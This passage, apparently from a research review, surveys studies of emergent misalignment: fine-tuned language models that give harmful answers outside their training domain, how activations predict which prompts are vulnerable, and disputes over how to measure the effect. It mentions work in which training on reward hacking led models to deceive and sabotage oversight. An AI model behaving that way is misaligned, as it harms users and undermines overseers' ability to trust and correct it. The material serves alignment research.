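Even a generally misaligned model doesn't answer every question harmfully. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could predict its answers from the activations that each question produces before fine-tuning. A linear model based on 150 random directions in those activations explained 22% to 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning. The prediction worked with activations from either the pre-trained model or the instruction-tuned model that they fine-tuned. This method can only identify which questions are vulnerable to harmful answers, not which solution training will reach.

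Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training data. They averaged the original model's activations over the harmful training prompts and measured each test prompt's distance from this average. The mean rank correlation between this distance and harmful answers after fine-tuning was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each combination.

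These results complicate the choice between a narrow and a general solution, because general misalignment seems to weaken with distance from the training data. It may also take different forms. In one model, Li and colleagues compared the activation directions that separated harmful from harmless answers after different kinds of fine-tuning. The medical-advice direction had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the financial-advice direction and −0.04 with the insecure-code direction. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice reduced its rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

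### How broad the misalignment is

A reader of the post by Turner and colleagues objected that the evidence for misalignment across domains is weaker than the headline results suggest. In the study by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions but only 5.7% of a set chosen in advance. A version trained to comply with harmful requests scored 5.2% on the second set. The newer datasets produce stronger effects, but they also resemble the test more closely, since both consist of people asking for advice in plain English. On this view, misalignment spreads easily between advice topics but only weakly from code to conversation.

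Turner and colleagues replied that the dispute depends on what counts as a domain. They define domains by subject, so they see a substantial jump when a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin suggests a pyramid scheme or the murder of a husband. They also pointed to work by OpenAI in which training on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) led to more deception and sabotage of oversight.

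Li and colleagues' results support part of the objection. When they rewrote the harmful training data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average although the content stayed the same. But format isn't the whole explanation, because models trained on insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in conversation.

Another objection, made in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, is that the usual judge counts answers as misaligned when they merely carry over the training topic or style, as when a model trained on fiction answers a serious safety question with a story. With a stricter judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary datasets showed lower rates of misalignment. Jan Betley replied that such errors matter less for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for comparing its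 strength between models, and that he had checked the original judge by hand for GPT-4o.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a test that separates these effects. The test measures changes in eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, so that general effects of fine-tuning don't count as emergent misalignment. The paper also notes that the competing explanations are hard to choose between because researchers have tested them on different models, data and training methods.
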